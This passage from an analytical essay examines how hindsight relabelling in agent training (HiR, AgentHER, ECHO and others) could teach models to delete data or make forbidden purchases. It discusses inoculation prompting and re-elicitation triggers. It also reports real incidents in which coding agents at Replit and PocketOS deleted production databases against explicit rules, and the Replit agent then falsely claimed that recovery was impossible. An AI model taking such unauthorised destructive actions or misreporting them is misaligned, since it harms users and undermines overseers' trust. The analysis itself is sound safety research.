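HiR's selection score could even favour such a run. Suppose the instruction has five constraints: leave the backups alone, log every deletion, report the space freed, finish within a minute, and answer in one sentence. One run destroys the backups but meets the other four constraints, so it scores 0.8 for constraints met. Another leaves the backups alone but doesn't log its deletions and answers in two sentences, so it scores 0.6. At step 100 this difference is worth 53 points, and HiR would rank the destructive run higher unless the other had much higher entropy. The share-of-constraints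 reward has the same flaw. It would give these runs 0.8 and 0.6, because it too counts a lost backup and an extra sentence as one broken constraint each.

### Does the penalty under the original instruction solve the problem?

Like HER, HiR keeps a copy of the destructive run under its original instruction, with a reward of 0, so training also pushes the model away from deleting backups. This helps, but the penalty applies to a prompt that mentions the backups, and the same run is still rewarded under a prompt that leaves them out.

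To see why that matters, suppose the agent's tendency to delete backups has two parts, its general inclination *a* to delete them while cleaning up and the effect *b* of being told not to. The probability of deletion is σ(*a* + *b*) with the prohibition and σ(*a*) without it, where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. At the start *a* and *b* are both 0, so the agent deletes the backups half the time with or without the prohibition.

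Now suppose that all six runs delete the backups. Each original copy gets a training weight of −1 and each relabelled copy gets +1. HiR's objective averages over the six originals and over the two relabelled copies separately, so the two groups push equally hard. After one update of size 1, the results are:

| Training data | *a* | *b* | Deletes backups when told not to | Deletes backups when nobody mentions them |
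|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Original copies only | −0.5 | −0.5 | 27% | 38% |
| Original and relabelled copies | 0 | −0.5 | 38% | 50% |

Training on the original copies alone makes the agent more careful in both situations, because part of what it learns from the prohibition carries over to prompts that don't mention backups. Adding the relabelled copies cancels this carry-over, so the agent learns to obey the prohibition but is as likely as before training to delete backups when nobody mentions them. The contrast may teach it to protect backups only when someone mentions them.

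This is an inference from the form of HiR's objective, and the numbers are invented. Zhang and colleagues did not train an agent on such runs, and their benchmarks test constraints that the prompt states. In a few examples, they found that HiR-trained models attended more to the words that express constraints in a prompt. This helps when the prompt contains all the constraints. It also fits the inference about backups, but attention is weak evidence of what causes a model's behaviour.

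Clipping could limit the damage. After the update in the table, the agent deletes backups 50% of the time without the prohibition and 38% with it, which gives an importance ratio of about 1.3. If the limit is 1.2, the relabelled copies stop making deletion more likely, while the original copies still make it less likely. But if the agent ignores the prohibition, the ratio is close to 1 and the relabelled copies have their full effect. Zhang and colleagues also report that clipping in their HiR experiments tended to remove connecting words rather than more informative ones. So it would be unwise to rely on clipping to block the token that determines whether the agent deletes the backups.

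Successful runs would help more. If some of the six runs had met every constraint, including leaving the backups alone, training would reward them under the original instruction, which would also make the agent less inclined to delete backups in general. The problem is therefore worst when every run fails, which is also when relabelling is most attractive.

### Constraints that users take for granted

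If agents already protected things that nobody mentioned, the lost lesson might not matter much. The evidence suggests that they often don't.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 48 computer tasks, each in a full version and in versions where some information was ambiguous or missing. They tested five models with four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) and judged every run against the full version. When the constraints were ambiguous or missing, the task completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that complied with the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

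Carelessness isn't the only cause of that fall. Some of the hidden constraints were access rules that an agent might have no way to guess, and the designers deliberately included tools that broke them. Still, a relabeller that looked only at completion would rate these runs almost as highly as the fully instructed ones. Huang and colleagues also estimate that most of the violations would remain even if someone answered the agents' requests for clarification.

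*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether agents respect unstated constraints that a careful agent could discover. In one example, a user says "Delete old documents to free up space" and assumes the agent will spare active projects and files without backups. The agent can look up which files these are before it acts, and the scoring can require it to check the backups before deleting anything. Across 205 simulated scenarios, 56 of them about irreversible actions with severe consequences, the best of 16 models met every requirement only 48.3% of the time. The test includes only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower. Newer models may also do better.

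Unstated constraints are a problem even without relabelling. *HINTBench* (2026) includes a case in which a user asks an agent to delete an old draft and the agent also deletes the final proposal. A verifier that checked only the stated instruction would count this run as a success, so there would be nothing to relabel. HiR's rule would add to the problem by turning stated constraints into unstated ones. In the backup example, the user named the files to protect, but the rule removes that protection from the training example.

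### Naming the damage in the new instruction

The relabeller could instead write "delete the temporary files and the backups", which is also accurate and ties deleting the backups to an explicit request.

Research on inoculation prompting suggests that the difference matters. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on programming answers that cheated by hard-coding the result of a visible test. The model learned to cheat when the training prompts were ordinary programming questions, but it cheated less on ordinary questions afterwards if the training prompts had explicitly asked for code that would pass only that test. With two of the four wordings they tried, it wrote correct programs more often than before training, although every answer in the training data cheated. Unrelated extra instructions worked much worse, so the improvement didn't come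 merely from changing the prompt.

In both cases the model trained on the same answers, and only the instructions differed. HiR's shortened instruction resembles the ordinary programming question, because in both the bad behaviour appears as a normal response to a normal request. An instruction that names the backups resembles the inoculation prompt, so by analogy it should do less to make deletion the default. But Wichers and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, leaving reinforcement learning to later work, and none of their four settings involved an agent destroying anything.

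Naming the damage is also risky, because the model still learns the behaviour and a prompt may bring it out again. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with inoculation prompts and found that the instruction "You write secure code" could still trigger broader misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculated models could behave well on standard tests but badly when the prompt contained certain cues. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), these cues can be similar to the training prompt, harmless, or opposite in meaning. "Do not touch the backups" is close to the opposite of "delete the backups", so the prohibition might become a trigger, though none of these studies tested that case.

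A safer rule would be to relabel a run only if every constraint it broke was a matter of preference. If it broke a constraint that protected something, developers would keep the original copy, with its reward of 0, and create no hindsight instruction. In the calculation above, this rule gives the middle row of the table, with deletion at 27% and 38%, but loses two extra training examples. Somebody would have to mark which constraints are protective before training starts, since HiR has no such category. The rule would also need a separate check for damage that no constraint covers.

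## Web and tool-using agents: relabelling by language models

HiR can only delete constraints from an existing instruction. But an agent using websites and software tools may fail its instruction and still achieve something it wasn't asked to do. To use such a run, developers need a new instruction, which a language model can write after reading the run.

*AgentHER* gives the example of an agent that has to find copper wire for under $5 per kilogram. The agent compares seven suppliers, but the cheapest charges $5.30, so the run fails. The relabeller changes the instruction to "Find copper wire suppliers and compare pricing", and the same run counts as a success. The relabelling does no harm because the agent only looked at prices.

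Suppose the user had written "find the cheapest copper wire, but don't order any", and the agent found the wire and ordered it. The label "find the cheapest copper wire" would leave out the forbidden order, just as "delete the temporary files" left out the lost backups.

### How AgentHER writes a new instruction

*AgentHER* processes each failed run in four stages. The first stage assigns the run to one of six types of failure: incomplete, constraint violation, wrong result, tool error, hallucination or off-topic. It also gives the run a weight *w* between 0 and 1, with lower weights for worse errors. The pipeline discards runs with a weight below 0.3 and runs with nothing worth relabelling, such as those that crashed with no output.

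The second stage ignores the original instruction and lists what the agent achieved. A language model can write this list. Alternatively, a rule that needs less compute can copy the first 200 characters of every tool response, except errors and trivial responses. That rule could miss some irreversible actions, because many systems delete a file without printing anything.

In the third stage, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction that would make the run a perfect success and rates its confidence. The original instruction is included only as a guide to style. If the confidence reaches a threshold θ, 0.5 by default, a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, checks the new instruction against the run. The pipeline tries up to three times, which gives bad instructions more chances to get through. If the judges wrongly accepted 5% of bad instructions, and their mistakes were independent across attempts, three attempts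 would let one through 14% of the time. The pseudocode also includes a fallback that can keep an instruction with a confidence of only 0.8θ, without the second model's approval.

The last stage turns the result into training data, either for supervised fine-tuning or for a variant of direct preference optimisation. Ordinary DPO compares two responses to one prompt. AgentHER instead compares two prompts for one run τ, with the hindsight instruction *ĝ* as the preferred prompt and the original instruction *g* as the rejected one:

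$$\mathcal{L} = -\,w \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau\mid \hat g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau\mid \hat g)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau\mid g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau\mid g)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference copy and β controls how strongly the loss responds to differences between them. In the usual derivation of DPO, a term that depends on the prompt cancels because both responses share that prompt. With two prompts the term doesn't cancel, so the derivation doesn't justify this loss, though it is still a reasonable way to contrast instructions.

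Like HiR, this loss makes the agent less likely to order wire when the user forbids it, but more likely to order it when the user doesn't mention it. The supervised fine-tuning data are worse in this respect because they leave out the original instruction.

### Better scores on web tasks

Liang Ding, the sole author, tested the method on two benchmarks. WebArena has 812 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and the code-hosting service GitLab. ToolBench has more than 16,000 tasks that require calls to online services. For WebArena, Ding collected 500 successful runs and 3,000 failed runs from GPT-3.5-turbo, deliberately chosen as a weak agent. The pipeline accepted 2,144 of the failed runs.

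The table shows the percentage of test tasks that Qwen2.5-7B completed after each kind of training. Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts reusable procedures from runs, was the best of the other training methods.

| Training data | WebArena, held-out tasks | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 44.6 |
| Failed runs with their original instructions | 13.9 | 54.8 |
| Successful runs only | 17.8 | 61.2 |
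| Agent Workflow Memory | 22.4 | 66.4 |
| AgentHER | 26.5 | 72.6 |

The held-out WebArena test has 200 tasks, so the improvement from 17.8% to 26.5% means about 17 more tasks. Three other models improved by 7.6 to 8.4 points on WebArena and by 7.6 to 10.7 points on ToolBench, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

Accurate labels account for only part of the gain. When Ding attached random instructions to the failed runs, the model still completed 20.4% of WebArena tasks, more than with successes alone. Without the confidence filter, human raters judged 15% of the labels wrong, but the model trained on them completed 22.3%. The model may learn useful things about web pages even from mislabelled runs. Because it can improve despite wrong labels, task success is a poor way to detect them, and a few harmful ones could go unnoticed.

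These results need independent confirmation. The paper is a preprint, and no replication seems to have appeared. Scores varied by less than half a point, or one task in 200, between training runs with different random seeds. When Li and colleagues trained a small model on demonstrations of household tasks, its scores varied by 3 to 4 points between seeds. The benchmarks and models differ, so this gap doesn't show an error, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment.

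### How a broken prohibition gets through

*AgentHER* treats constraint violations as minor errors and gives them a weight of at least 0.3, so they stay in the data. It treats "catastrophic tool misuse" as a major error and discards it. The two categories overlap, which makes this safeguard unreliable. For example, an agent that orders wire against the user's wishes has both broken a constraint and misused a tool. The pipeline may keep or discard the run depending on how the detector classifies the error, and the detector's prompt includes nothing about permission or whether anyone can undo the action.

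It is unclear whether a language model made this choice in the main experiments. One comparison describes a language-model detector as an upgrade to the full system, which suggests that the full system used keyword lists, but the cost estimates include a model call for this stage. A keyword list could detect an error message, but it would be less reliable at distinguishing a permitted order from a forbidden one.

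Developers would lose a lot of data if they threw away every run that violated a constraint. These violations make up 30.7% of the WebArena failures and 17.6% of those on ToolBench, and Ding found that they were among the most useful runs to relabel. Most of them may be as harmless as the copper-wire search. In another example, the agent was asked to find a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that was open late on Sundays and had a vegan menu. The new instruction asked only for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu. The recorded rationale was that the missing constraints were "absent from the new prompt and therefore satisfied vacuously". This reasoning is fine when the missing constraint is a Michelin star, but it would also excuse an agent that ignored the instruction "don't order any".

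Later checks can't correct this, because the second model sees only the new instruction and the run. Ding also hid the original instruction and the reason for the failure from the human raters. This kept the earlier verdict from influencing them, but it also kept them from knowing what the user had forbidden. Since they saw every step, they might have objected to an order that was obviously out of place, but they couldn't have recognised a forbidden order that looked normal.

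The reported label precision of 97.1% measures something narrower than a developer might assume. Three raters, all doctoral students in language processing, judged whether each run was a correct and complete demonstration of its new instruction. For WebArena, they checked 137 pairs that both models had accepted, so 97.1% corresponds to 133 valid pairs. If a rater approved "find the cheapest copper wire" for the run that ordered some, that approval would have raised the score, even though the instruction didn't ask for a purchase.

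Some of the other percentages don't match the stated sample sizes. On ToolBench, raters checked 132 accepted pairs and the paper reports 96.0% precision, but 126 valid pairs would give 95.5% and 127 would give 96.2%. Weighting might explain the difference.

### A wrong label that both models accepted

One of Ding's examples of successful relabelling appears to contain a mistake. The user asked which of their open issues on a GitLab project had gone 30 days without an update. The agent opened a page showing 11 open issues, filtered for those updated since 9 April, and got 8. It then reported 8 open issues, all recent, and said it had found no stale ones.

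According to the detector, no issue matched the request. But if the page showed 11 open issues and only 8 were recent, the user probably wanted the other 3. The agent had reversed the filter and then overlooked the issues it removed.

The new instruction asked for all open issues assigned to the user, with their labels and last-updated dates. The two models accepted it with confidence scores of 0.86 and 0.91, because the run had returned 11 issues. The web page listed 11, but the agent's summary mentioned only 8. The published version of the run is condensed, so the full answer may have contained more. But on the published evidence, the run fails both its old and new instructions, and a model trained on it would learn to give an incomplete list when asked for everything.

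A likely cause is that the second model looks for evidence in the tool responses, which did list 11 issues. Its prompt has no specific instruction to compare the agent's final answer with those responses. A separate check of the final answer would probably have caught the error, but it wouldn't catch an unwanted order, because the agent could place one and still report the cheapest supplier correctly.

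### How accurate the labels need to be

Even good relabellers make mistakes, so Ding derived a condition for when training on imperfect labels is worthwhile. Let *p* be the precision, the share of accepted labels that are correct. Let Δ be the gain from a correct label and ε the harm from a wrong one. On average, training helps if

$$p\,\Delta - (1-p)\,\varepsilon > 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon < \frac{p}{1-p}\,\Delta$$

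With *p* = 0.971, the right-hand side is (0.971/0.029)Δ, or about 33Δ. Training therefore helps as long as a wrong label does less than 33 times as much harm as a correct one does good. An incomplete list of issues probably does much less harm than that.

Suppose a label that teaches an agent to destroy data does 1,000 times as much harm as a correct label does good. Precision must then exceed 1,000/1,001, or just over 99.9%, for the labels to do more good than harm overall. Among the 2,144 accepted WebArena runs, three of these harmful labels would outweigh the benefit of all the others. The figure of 1,000 is invented, and nobody has measured the real one.

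It is also hard to show that a relabeller is accurate enough. The last column below gives the number of randomly chosen labels that raters would have to check, finding no bad ones, to be 95% confident that the precision is high enough.

| Harm of a wrong label, relative to the gain from a correct one | Precision needed | Labels to check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 90.9% | 32 |
| 33 times | 97.1% | about 100 |
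| 100 times | 99.0% | about 300 |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% | about 3,000 |

Ding's raters checked 137 WebArena labels and found 4 bad ones. With a sample that small, the true precision could plausibly be between 92.7% and 98.9%, so the limit of 33 could be as low as about 13 or as high as about 87. The raters took about three hours to check 200 labels, so 3,000 would take each of them about 45 hours. That is feasible, but worthwhile only if the raters could also see the original instructions.

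Even perfect precision wouldn't solve the problem, because the calculation counts a label as correct whenever the run satisfies its new instruction. "Find the cheapest copper wire" is correct in this sense, so an unwanted order adds to *p* instead of ε. An earlier version of the paper estimated the gain and discussed the harm of noisy labels in points of task success, which wouldn't reflect the harm of an unwanted order because the agent can still complete the benchmark task.

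The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent. If a relabeller regularly leaves out prohibitions, the resulting examples all contain the same mistake, and the harm could grow faster than the number of examples. Repeated training could make this worse. In two further rounds, Ding collected new failures from the newly trained agent, relabelled them and retrained on all the data so far. Task success rose from 26.5% to 27.9% and then 28.2%. If the first round had made unwanted orders more common, the second would have collected more runs that contained them. Ding describes the bound as a plausibility argument and not a guarantee for deployment, which seems fair.

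### Labelling every goal the agent achieved

*AgentHER* relabels only failed runs and trains on the complete run. Li and colleagues' method, Hindsight Supervised Learning, looks for goals the agent achieved in every run, including successful ones. In an example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the agent has to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. It puts a mug in the fridge instead, so the relabeller records a success at putting a mug in the fridge. For each goal achieved, the method keeps the run only up to the step where the agent achieved it.

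The agent was pursuing something else at the time, so many of its steps may have been pointless for the new goal. A language model therefore marks each step as relevant or irrelevant. Training ignores the irrelevant steps but leaves them in the history that the agent reads:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \text{history},\, g')$$

where $z_t$ is 1 for a relevant step and 0 for an irrelevant one, *T* is the number of steps and $g'$ is the new goal. The method also draws a run for training with a weight of $(n/T)^{0.8}\, n$, where *n* is the number of relevant steps. A run with 8 relevant steps out of 10 gets a weight of 6.7, and one with 8 out of 40 gets 2.2. This favours runs that are efficient but not trivially short.

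Li and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model and used a seventy-billion-parameter model to relabel its runs. In unfamiliar rooms in ALFWorld, the small model completed 78.4% of tasks after training on demonstrations alone and 97.8% with the relabelled runs added. Averaged over three seeds, the scores were 75.9% and 96.3%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop where each run ends with a purchase, the average score rose only from 63.8 to 67.0 out of 100. The researchers say the gain was smaller because a WebShop run can achieve only one goal.

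With only 800 demonstrations, the full method, which corrects for inefficient runs, succeeded 83.6% of the time in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 58.2% when training included the irrelevant steps. With all the demonstrations, relabelling only the final goal of failed runs scored 70.2%, which was worse than no relabelling. AgentHER succeeded with failed runs alone, but it started with a much weaker agent, which failed more often and so supplied more runs to relabel.

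These corrections could also keep some damaging actions out of the training data, although Li and colleagues designed them for efficiency. If the agent finds the cheapest wire and then orders it, relabelling the run as a search for the wire would cut the run before the order. If the agent places the order first, the relabeller could mark that step as irrelevant, so the agent wouldn't learn to imitate it. The agent wouldn't learn to avoid ordering either, because training ignores the irrelevant step rather than penalising it.

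Relevance is also different from safety. Suppose a user asks an agent to stop a shop's newsletter, and the agent deletes the user's account. The relabeller would have good reason to mark the deletion as relevant, because it does stop the newsletter. The relabeller may also reject useful precautions. With the ALFWorld prompt, it judges whether each step is necessary for the goal, and a precaution usually isn't. For example, an agent can stop a newsletter without first checking which other services depend on the account. With a similar prompt for websites, the relabeller might mark that check as irrelevant, so the agent wouldn't learn to make it.

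The sampling weights would add to this bias. A run with six necessary steps gets a weight of 6. If the agent adds two safety checks that the relabeller considers irrelevant, the weight falls to 4.8, so training uses the careful run about 20% less often. Nobody has tested this effect. Rewarding speed was sensible in the household tasks, which offer little reason to be careful.

Li and colleagues checked 200 labels by hand and found 180 correct. One of the wrong labels required the agent to put a tomato in the fridge, but the agent had only used the fridge to cool it. By Ding's formula, relabelling with 90% precision helps overall if a wrong label does less than nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. The large gains suggest that mistakes like this one do much less harm than that.

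AgentHER acknowledges that its benchmarks assume all goals are equally valuable and safe, and that an unintended goal in the real world might be worthless or malicious. It suggests comparing each new goal with the user's instruction and using a separate safety model to filter out or penalise malicious goals. The comparison would bring back the information that AgentHER hides from its second model. It would also need to consider side effects, because a run can do harm even when its new goal, such as "find the cheapest copper wire", is harmless.

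### Rewriting what the agent did

The methods so far change the instruction but keep the recorded actions. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) lets the language model rewrite both. Its method, ECHO, stores written advice that the agent reads before its next attempt, and it doesn't train the model.

In ECHO, GPT-4o summarises each run, lists goals that the agent could have achieved, and writes a short plan for each. In one case, the agent failed to pick up a grey key but had seen a grey star on the way. ECHO wrote a plan for reaching the star, although the agent had never tried to. If ECHO later writes a shorter plan for the same goal, it replaces the old one.

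Hu and colleagues tested ECHO in ten small grid worlds, each with four rooms and four objects. The agent had to fetch 16 randomly chosen objects in turn, with repeats, and the world returned to its starting state after every attempt. ECHO earned an average reward 80% higher than an agent without memory and 42% higher than the next best method. In a second test, agents answered 248 questions by contacting simulated colleagues in five organisations. ECHO used about 1.6 fewer messages per question than the basic agent, but Reflexion, a method that writes general notes about past attempts, was slightly more accurate than ECHO.

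ECHO stores each new plan before any agent has carried it out, whereas HER relabels steps that actually happened. Hu and colleagues therefore gave 40 of ECHO's plans to an agent, which reached the goal in 34 cases. In four of the six failures the agent didn't follow the plan, and in the other two the plan contained an impossible step.

An impossible step wastes a few moves in a grid world, but on a live website, nobody may find out that a plan deletes something until an agent first tries to follow it. Preferring shorter plans may increase this risk, because "delete the old project" is shorter than "export the old project, check the export, then delete it". Hu and colleagues say that very short, ineffective plans were rare in their experience, but a plan without a backup can work well and still cause a loss that is noticed only when someone needs the backup.

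ECHO has one practical advantage over fine-tuning. Its plans are ordinary text, so a developer can read them and delete a dangerous one from memory. Removing the effect of one bad example from a trained model is much harder. This helps only if somebody finds the plan before the agent uses it.

### Giving no credit for failed actions

Kruengkrai and Yoshino (2025), in *Teaching Text Agents to Learn Sequential Decision Making from Failure*, address mistakes within successful runs. An agent might try to close a table, get the response "Nothing happens", and then complete its task. Ordinary training on successful runs would reinforce this mistake along with the rest of the run.

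Their solution is to give an action zero return if the environment answers with a known failure message. The training objective becomes

$$\hat J(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A(o_t)\, \log p_\theta(a_t \mid \text{history})$$

where $o_t$ is the environment's response. In a successful run, $A(o_t)$ is 0 after a failure message and 1 otherwise. The failed action stays in the history, so the agent still learns what to do after such a mistake. Kruengkrai and Yoshino had tried deleting failed actions from the data, but this made the agent explore less and hardly improved its results.

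The researchers first trained GPT-2 medium, a small language model, on 42 expert demonstrations from ALFWorld. The agent then practised for 4,000 episodes. They report that their approach beat strong baselines in both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments.

The failure message is a misleading signal for irreversible actions, though. "Nothing happens" means that the action changed nothing, so it did no damage. An agent that deletes the wrong account gets a confirmation instead, and if it then completes its task, the deletion gets full credit. The rule therefore ignores some harmless mistakes but can reinforce a destructive one that produces no failure message.

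Developers could adapt the objective by adding certain confirmations to the list of messages that earn no credit. An order confirmation, for example, would earn nothing unless the user had asked for an order. This would need a classifier that reads the original instruction as well as the response. Kruengkrai and Yoshino suggest a classifier, but for environments with more varied failure messages. Zero credit would only stop training from encouraging the unrequested action. To discourage it, developers would need a negative return or a preference for a run that avoided it.

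Kruengkrai and Yoshino also build new training runs by combining a successful run with a failed one that had the same goal. They take actions that appear only in the failed run, insert them into the successful one, and mark each with "Nothing happens". One practice session of 4,000 episodes could supply 2,468 of these combined runs.

The inserted message can be false. In the paper's illustration, the failed agent takes a knife from a countertop, and the combined run presents this as an action with no effect. A misplaced knife matters little, but the same procedure could insert "delete the account" and record that nothing happened. The deletion would receive no credit, so the agent wouldn't learn to imitate it directly, but it would still read a history in which deleting an account had no consequences.

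Nobody in these four projects counted destructive or unauthorised actions after training. They measured task success, rewards, answer accuracy and the number of messages, so it is unknown whether relabelling makes web agents more likely to take such actions. Developers could test this by fine-tuning two copies of the same model on equal numbers of relabelled runs, with runs that broke a prohibition included in only one copy's training set. They would then give both copies tasks in which the forbidden action is possible but the instruction doesn't mention it, and count how often each copy takes it. The training would cost little, since Ding estimates $7.18 for relabelling 3,000 runs and fine-tuning the seven-billion-parameter model. Most of the work would be building the test tasks and checking which runs broke a prohibition.

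## Coding agents that delete data: what label the run should get

Coding agents can run commands on live systems, so a failed run may do damage. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, whose service builds software from written descriptions, deleted a company's live database. Press reports describe what the user had forbidden, what the agent deleted and what happened to the data afterwards, so the case is a good test of how to label such a run.

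### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, had been trying Replit for about a week. According to Heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a standing rule in the project file replit.md required the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. Lemkin had also declared a "code and action freeze", which Fortune (2025) describes as a measure to prevent any changes to live systems.

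During the freeze, the agent ran `npm run db:push`, which deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had acted without permission because the database appeared empty.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin wrote in a 19 July post, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), that the rollback had worked. Fortune describes a manual recovery and Heise an imported backup, but in all three accounts Lemkin got the data back.

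Most of these details come from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is weak evidence of why it ran the command, because a language model produces such explanations afterwards, and this one was wrong about something much easier to check.

A relabeller reading the log could make two mistakes. It could miss the deletion, because `npm run` starts whatever script the project has stored under the given name, and the name `db:push` doesn't show that the command will delete anything. It could also class the deletion as irreversible by relying on the agent's statement about rollback. Lemkin had already complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind invented data and false reports, so the agent's own summary would be a poor basis for any label.

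### Whether a log shows that data can be recovered

A deletion in April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and the hosting company published accounts. The customer, PocketOS, makes software for car-rental businesses and kept its database with the hosting company, Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the customer's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He was using the coding tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

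The agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, which deleted the live database and apparently its backups. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also called deleting a database volume the most "irreversible action possible".

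More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data, so he restored a backup that was three months old. By 27 April, Railway had recovered the database, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* reports Railway's explanation that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site and that the request had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

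Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same kind of request. That customer, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, asked whether even a low-level copy survived. A Railway employee answered that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The same kind of request has therefore had three different consequences:

| When someone sent the `volumeDelete` request | What happened to the data |
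|---|---|
| 13 April 2026, another customer | Railway's employee called the loss permanent, and the thread records no recovery |
| 24 April 2026, the PocketOS agent | Railway recovered it within days |
| After Railway changed its system that month | Customers can undo the deletion for 48 hours |

A relabeller given only the request can't tell these cases apart. The agent's own description doesn't help either, since the Replit and PocketOS agents both wrongly described their deletions as permanent.

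A log can also make a deletion look safer than it was. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports a developer's account of an agent that was repairing a collection of software. The developer had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. While clearing out a test folder, the agent followed 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but pointed to the live files. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 should have been deleted. The project used Git, which records earlier versions of files, but the clean-up also deleted Git's stored copies. Git could then list thousands of file names but not restore their contents. A relabeller who saw only that the project used Git might assume that the files were recoverable. The story rests on a single Reddit post that has since disappeared.

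Recovering deleted data doesn't undo all the harm. Railway later restored the data PocketOS had lost, but before that, on the Saturday after the deletion, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

It seems better to label a deletion by what the agent knew and had permission to do than by whether somebody later found a backup. If a developer kept only the runs in which a hosting company restored the deleted data, deletion would look harmless in the training data.

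### Leaving the prohibition out

Suppose a developer wants to train on a run like Replit's. The instruction is "Find out why the app shows no data", and the rule against unapproved changes is in replit.md. The agent reads the code, queries the database, gets no rows, runs `db:push` and reports what it did.

A relabeller could write "Bring the database into line with the code" and leave out the rule. As with the backup example, the model would then learn that destroying data is an ordinary part of a repair.

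With coding agents, the effect of relabelling also depends on where the rule is stored. The agent may read the rule from replit.md at the start of every run, while the relabeller replaces only the user's message. The training example would then still contain the rule against unapproved changes, followed by an unapproved change labelled as a success.

In the simple model from the backup example, the agent starts out deleting data half the time, whether or not a rule forbids it. After one supervised update on a relabelled run with the rule removed, it deletes data 62% of the time in both situations. If the rule stays in the training example, the agent still deletes data 62% of the time when no rule is present, but 73% of the time when one is, so it has learned to delete data more often when told not to.

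A relabeller therefore needs everything the agent read, including project files and the tool's built-in instructions. Even that may not be enough. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted prohibits destructive Git commands but doesn't mention storage volumes. A check that compared the run only with its written rules might find no violation, even though nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

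### Asking for the deletion

The relabeller could instead write "Delete the production database". This label is also accurate and, like an inoculation prompt, might make the agent less likely to delete data when nobody has asked it to.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose σ(*a*) is the probability that the agent deletes the database when nobody mentions deletion, and a request adds *c*, which makes the probability σ(*a* + *c*). Supervised fine-tuning on a run that deleted the database pushes *a* upwards by an amount proportional to

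$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\log \sigma(a+c) = 1-\sigma(a+c)$$

If the agent would almost certainly have deleted the database under the new instruction, this quantity is close to zero and the agent's general tendency to delete hardly changes. The table shows the effect of one update of size 1 on an agent that initially deletes the database 12% of the time when not asked to (*a* = −2). The numbers are invented.

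| Hindsight instruction | Deletes under this instruction, before | Deletes under this instruction, after | Deletes when nobody mentions it, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention deletion (*c* = 0) | 12% | 25% | 25% |
| Hints at deletion (*c* = 1) | 27% | 61% | 22% |
| Clearly requests deletion (*c* = 5) | 95% | 96% | 12% |

An explicit request protects the agent's ordinary behaviour only if the agent would already have obeyed it. A weak request gives little protection and makes the agent much more likely to act on similar hints.

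The experiments partly support this. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training and how well it suppressed the behaviour afterwards. The correlations between the two were 0.57 for cheating on programming tests, 0.57 for agreeing with a user's wrong answers, 0.69 for abusive replies and 0.90 for relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. But the calculation would not have predicted the success of one of the best prompts for the programming task, an example of cheating that had produced no cheating before training.

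Tan and colleagues similarly propose that a prompt that makes the behaviour less surprising reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, half in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples only, the trained model reliably answered in French. This suggests that developers could add a request for deletion to the destructive runs only.

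Training a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can also make it misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets of narrow bad behaviour, the broader misbehaviour fell sharply in each case. But the models still showed the narrow behaviour, even without the prompt. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt targeted the broad misbehaviour. For a coding agent, deletion is the narrow behaviour, so training with a vague instruction such as "act carelessly" probably wouldn't prevent it.

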